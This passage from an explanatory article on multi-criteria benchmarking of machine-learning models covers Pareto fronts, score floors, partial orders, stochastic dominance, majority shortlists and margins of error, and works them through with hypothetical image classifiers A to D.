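|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 14.2 |
| 6 | 16.5 |

Ilienko and Jin (2026) prove in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that when n models are compared on d criteria, the number of models off the Pareto front tends to zero once d is well above 2 log₂ n. When d is near that value, the number off the front is roughly Poisson with mean n²/2^d. The threshold is about nine criteria for 20 models and about 17 for 326, the number Hesse and colleagues tested.

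Real criteria are rarely independent. The front is smaller when the criteria tend to agree and larger when they conflict. *Balancing Pareto Front exploration of Non-dominated Tournament Genetic Algorithm (B-NTGA)* (2024) cites results for combinatorial optimisation problems, where the front contained under 5% of solutions with two objectives, about half with seven and over 99% with twenty.

Testing on more datasets can enlarge the front too. In *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024) remove a classifier from the Pareto front only if a single other classifier dominates it on every dataset. All seven classifiers were on the front when compared on accuracy and two running times across the 80 OpenML datasets from the voting comparison.

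### Minimum scores

A buyer can narrow the front by setting a minimum on one criterion and ranking the remaining models by another. If perturbed accuracy must be at least 70%, B and C qualify, and B has the higher clean accuracy. If the ratio must be at least 0.9, C and D qualify, and C has the higher clean accuracy. The table shows which hypothetical model has the highest clean accuracy at each possible minimum.

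| Model selected | Floor on perturbed accuracy (%) | Floor on robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 60 | Up to 0.67 |
| B | Above 60, up to 74 | Above 0.67, up to 0.86 |
| C | Above 74, up to 76 | Above 0.86, up to 0.95 |
| D | Never | Above 0.95, up to 0.975 |
| None | Above 76 | Above 0.975 |

A small change to the floor can change which model is chosen. Raising the minimum ratio from 0.85 to 0.9 replaces B with C, which is six points less accurate on clean data and two points more accurate under noise. Someone who knew the results could pick a floor that selected any of the four models. The buyer should therefore base the floor on their needs and set it before seeing the scores.

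Limits on time and money often come from outside in this way. Santhanam and colleagues note that a search system in use has to meet limits on response time, memory and hardware budget, so the most accurate system may not be an option. For unfamiliar questions with 16 threads, the best choice is BT-SPLADE-L under a limit of 100 milliseconds, ColBERTv2-M under 150 and ColBERTv2-L under 200. With one thread, BT-SPLADE-L is the best choice under all three limits. A response-time limit therefore means little unless the report also names the machine.

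A floor on robustness is most useful when failures are rare but severe. If 1% of a buyer's images are noisy, A has the highest deployed accuracy, and B is the better choice only if an error on a noisy image is more than about 28 times as harmful as one on a clean image. A buyer who can estimate that ratio should use it in the weighted formula, which also gives credit for scores above the minimum. But if the error is a missed tumour or a crash, many people would refuse to offset it against convenience elsewhere, and a floor lets them exclude any model below the minimum regardless of its other scores.

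Sampling error also complicates floors. With 1,000 noisy images, B's 74% has a margin of error of 2.7 points and C's 76% has a margin of 2.6. If the floor is 73%, B passes on its measured score, but the bottom of its range is 71.3%. A buyer who wants the whole range above the floor would have to take C, so the rule must specify whether the floor applies to the measured score or to the bottom of the range.

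### Partial orders over many tests

A partial order ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) argue that forcing a complete order hides that two candidates may be incomparable. They rank one candidate above another only if it dominates the other, and make a separate partial order for each test.

Rodemann and Blocher applied this to three optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), momentum and Adam. They compared the optimisers on eight training problems by the lowest error reached in a fixed time and the time needed to reach a given error. They then used a score called depth to measure how typical each of the eight partial orders was, rather than merging them. A set of partial orders "contains" another order if that order includes every comparison that all the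 orders in the set share and none that they all lack. An order's depth is the share of suitably small sets of orders that contain it.

The most typical order had a depth of 0.65 and the least typical 0.29. The least typical order came from a network trained on the text of *War and Peace*, where SGD beat momentum and Adam, which are both meant to improve on it. Rodemann and Blocher suspect that the network's older design explains this result, and suggest that anyone testing optimisers for modern designs could leave this problem out. For robustness, an unusual order may be the one to keep. If fog reversed an order that held under seven other changes, a buyer in a foggy region would need the fog result most.

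Jansen and colleagues instead pool the tests using a method called generalised stochastic dominance. They illustrate it with invented accuracy and training speed results for two classifiers, labelled X and Y here.

| Classifier | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Y | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

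Neither dominates the other on every dataset, so both are on the Pareto front. But if the next dataset is equally likely to resemble any of these four, Y has the same distribution of results as X, except that its most accurate slow result is 0.99 instead of 0.96. Y is therefore the better choice for anyone who prefers higher accuracy at the same speed, however they weigh accuracy against speed.

In general, X dominates Y in this sense if

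expected u(X) ≥ expected u(Y), for every utility function u that fits the scores

A utility function fits if it never decreases when a score improves and reflects the size of differences on criteria where size is meaningful. Jansen and colleagues treat accuracy as such a criterion but use only the order of robustness scores, because there are competing definitions of robustness and the amount of noise in a test is arbitrary. The resulting front is never larger than the Pareto front. An earlier paper, *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022), used the same kind of comparison on 16 datasets.

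On the OpenML data, the new front contained three of the seven classifiers: random forest, k-nearest neighbours and CART. CART dominated XGBoost, which implies that CART's average accuracy was at least as high. That is surprising, since CART is a single decision tree and XGBoost combines many. The reason may be that OpenML's users choose their own settings for the results they upload, which Jansen and colleagues warn makes the results less representative.

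They also give a test for whether a classifier belongs on the front, accounting for the datasets being only a sample. They applied it to a new rule-based classifier called CRE, using accuracy, robustness to altered features and robustness to altered labels as the criteria. Over 62 datasets, they could not rule out that any of five established classifiers dominated CRE. This does not prove that one did, because the test assumes the new classifier is not on the front unless the data show otherwise.

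The method needs results from many datasets. With one noise test, it cannot narrow the choice between A, B and C further than the Pareto front does.

### Shortlists by majority

Pairwise majority can also produce a partial answer when its comparisons form a cycle. If no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. The buyer then chooses from the group by whatever matters most, such as accuracy.

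Of the 80 OpenML datasets, 40 had a complete majority order and another 21 had a single winner. In 18 of the remaining 19, the group was smaller than the full set of seven. None of the criteria measured robustness, so the counts cannot show how often a comparison that includes robustness would produce a shortlist.

For the hypothetical models, the group based on clean and perturbed accuracy is A, B and C, the same as the Pareto front. But the two methods can disagree. Suppose three criteria rank four models in the orders WXYZ, ZWXY and YZWX. By majority, W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W, so the group includes all four. Yet W beats X on every criterion, so nobody should choose X. A tester can avoid this problem by removing dominated models from the shortlist.

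### Margins of error and ties

Many comparisons ignore sampling error. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, surveyed papers on text generation and found that 28.0% of those from 2024 used statistical inference, down from 32.6% in 2022. Of the 2024 papers, 88.0% evaluated several metrics separately, but only 7.6% compared systems on all of them together.

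The usual 95% margin for an accuracy a measured on n images is 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). With 1,000 images, A's clean accuracy is 90 ± 1.9 and B's is 86 ± 2.2. If their errors are independent, the 4-point gap between them has a margin of 2.8 points, so the models are not tied even though their ranges just overlap.

When both models see the same images, the tester can do better than assume independence. If b is the share of images that only one model gets right and c the share that only the other gets right, the margin for the gap is

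1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

If B and C made errors independently, the margin of error for the two-point gap between them under noise would be 3.8 points. But if only C were right on 4% of the images and only B on 2%, the margin would be 1.5 points, smaller than C's lead. Publishing each model's result on every image lets readers calculate this margin for any pair of models.

Comparing many models produces false differences by chance. Twenty equally good models form 190 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would wrongly find a difference in about nine or ten of them. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons is a simple, cautious correction.

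Finding no clear difference between two models isn't enough to call them equivalent. For that, a tester has to decide what gap would be too small to matter and show that the whole range for the gap is smaller than that. If the models' errors are independent, C's lead over B under noise could be anywhere from −1.8 to 5.8 points. If the buyer cares about gaps of three points, the test has not shown that the models differ or that they are equivalent.

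A range of ranks can express this uncertainty. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. These ranges cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. Retraining a model, or measuring speed on a busier computer, can also change the order. Gordienko and colleagues examined cases where accuracy, time and answer length gave language models a complete order, and tested whether timing errors would change it. The winner stayed the same under every possible change of up to 10% in the models' running times in 86% of cases, but the complete order did so in only 67%. Naming only a winner can therefore be safer than publishing a full ranking.

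### When readers want one winner

A buyer usually has to deploy one model, and a Pareto front of five models doesn't help much if the buyer lacks the time or knowledge to choose among them. Santhanam and colleagues want leaderboards to give a single full ranking, with weights that openly reflect a set of values. An unranked table also gives developers little to aim for, and many readers would probably sort it by the first column, which is usually clean accuracy.

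Jansen and colleagues recommend their method for checking whether a new classifier could improve on existing ones or can be ruled out from the start. They accept that it is not mainly for finding the best algorithm, so it is useful to researchers but does not solve a buyer's problem of which model to choose.

Each buyer needs one model, but different buyers may need different ones. An organiser can publish the front along with a ranking for each of a few typical uses, and buyers can look up the use closest to their own. If the best models for that use are still tied, a buyer can choose between them by price or convenience, or even at random.

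### A report on the four models

A report on models A to D could begin with the test conditions. The tester ran all four on the same 1,000 photographs, first unaltered and then with random noise of one fixed strength. The tester also ran A and B on photographs with artificial fog. Nobody tested the models against attacks, or on photographs taken with new cameras or in real bad weather.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under noise (%) | Accuracy in fog (%) | On the front for clean images and noise |
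|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 ± 1.9 | 60 ± 3.0 | 80 ± 2.5 | Yes |
| B | 86 ± 2.2 | 74 ± 2.7 | 74 ± 2.7 | Yes |
| C | 80 ± 2.5 | 76 ± 2.6 | Not tested | Yes |
| D | 40 ± 3.0 | 39 ± 3.0 | Not tested | No |

The next table gives deployed accuracy for two uses. In the first, 10% of images are noisy, so clean accuracy has a weight of 0.9 and noisy accuracy a weight of 0.1. In the second, 50% are noisy, so each has a weight of 0.5. All errors count equally. The possible ranks are calculated assuming independent errors and adjusted for the six comparisons between models within each use.

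| Model | Noise in 10% of images (%) | Possible ranks | Noise in 50% of images (%) | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.0 | 1–2 | 75.0 | 2–3 |
| B | 84.8 | 1–2 | 80.0 | 1–2 |
| C | 79.6 | 3 | 78.0 | 1–3 |
| D | 39.9 | 4 | 39.5 | 4 |

The measured order is A, B, C, D with little noise and B, C, A, D with a lot. In the noisier use, B is clearly better than A, but C is not clearly different from either. The table gives ranges because calling B and C tied, and C and A tied, would wrongly suggest that B and A are tied too. If the gaps stayed the same, 10,000 photographs would be enough to separate every pair in both uses. A buyer who expects fog should ignore these orders and ask for C to be run on the fog test.
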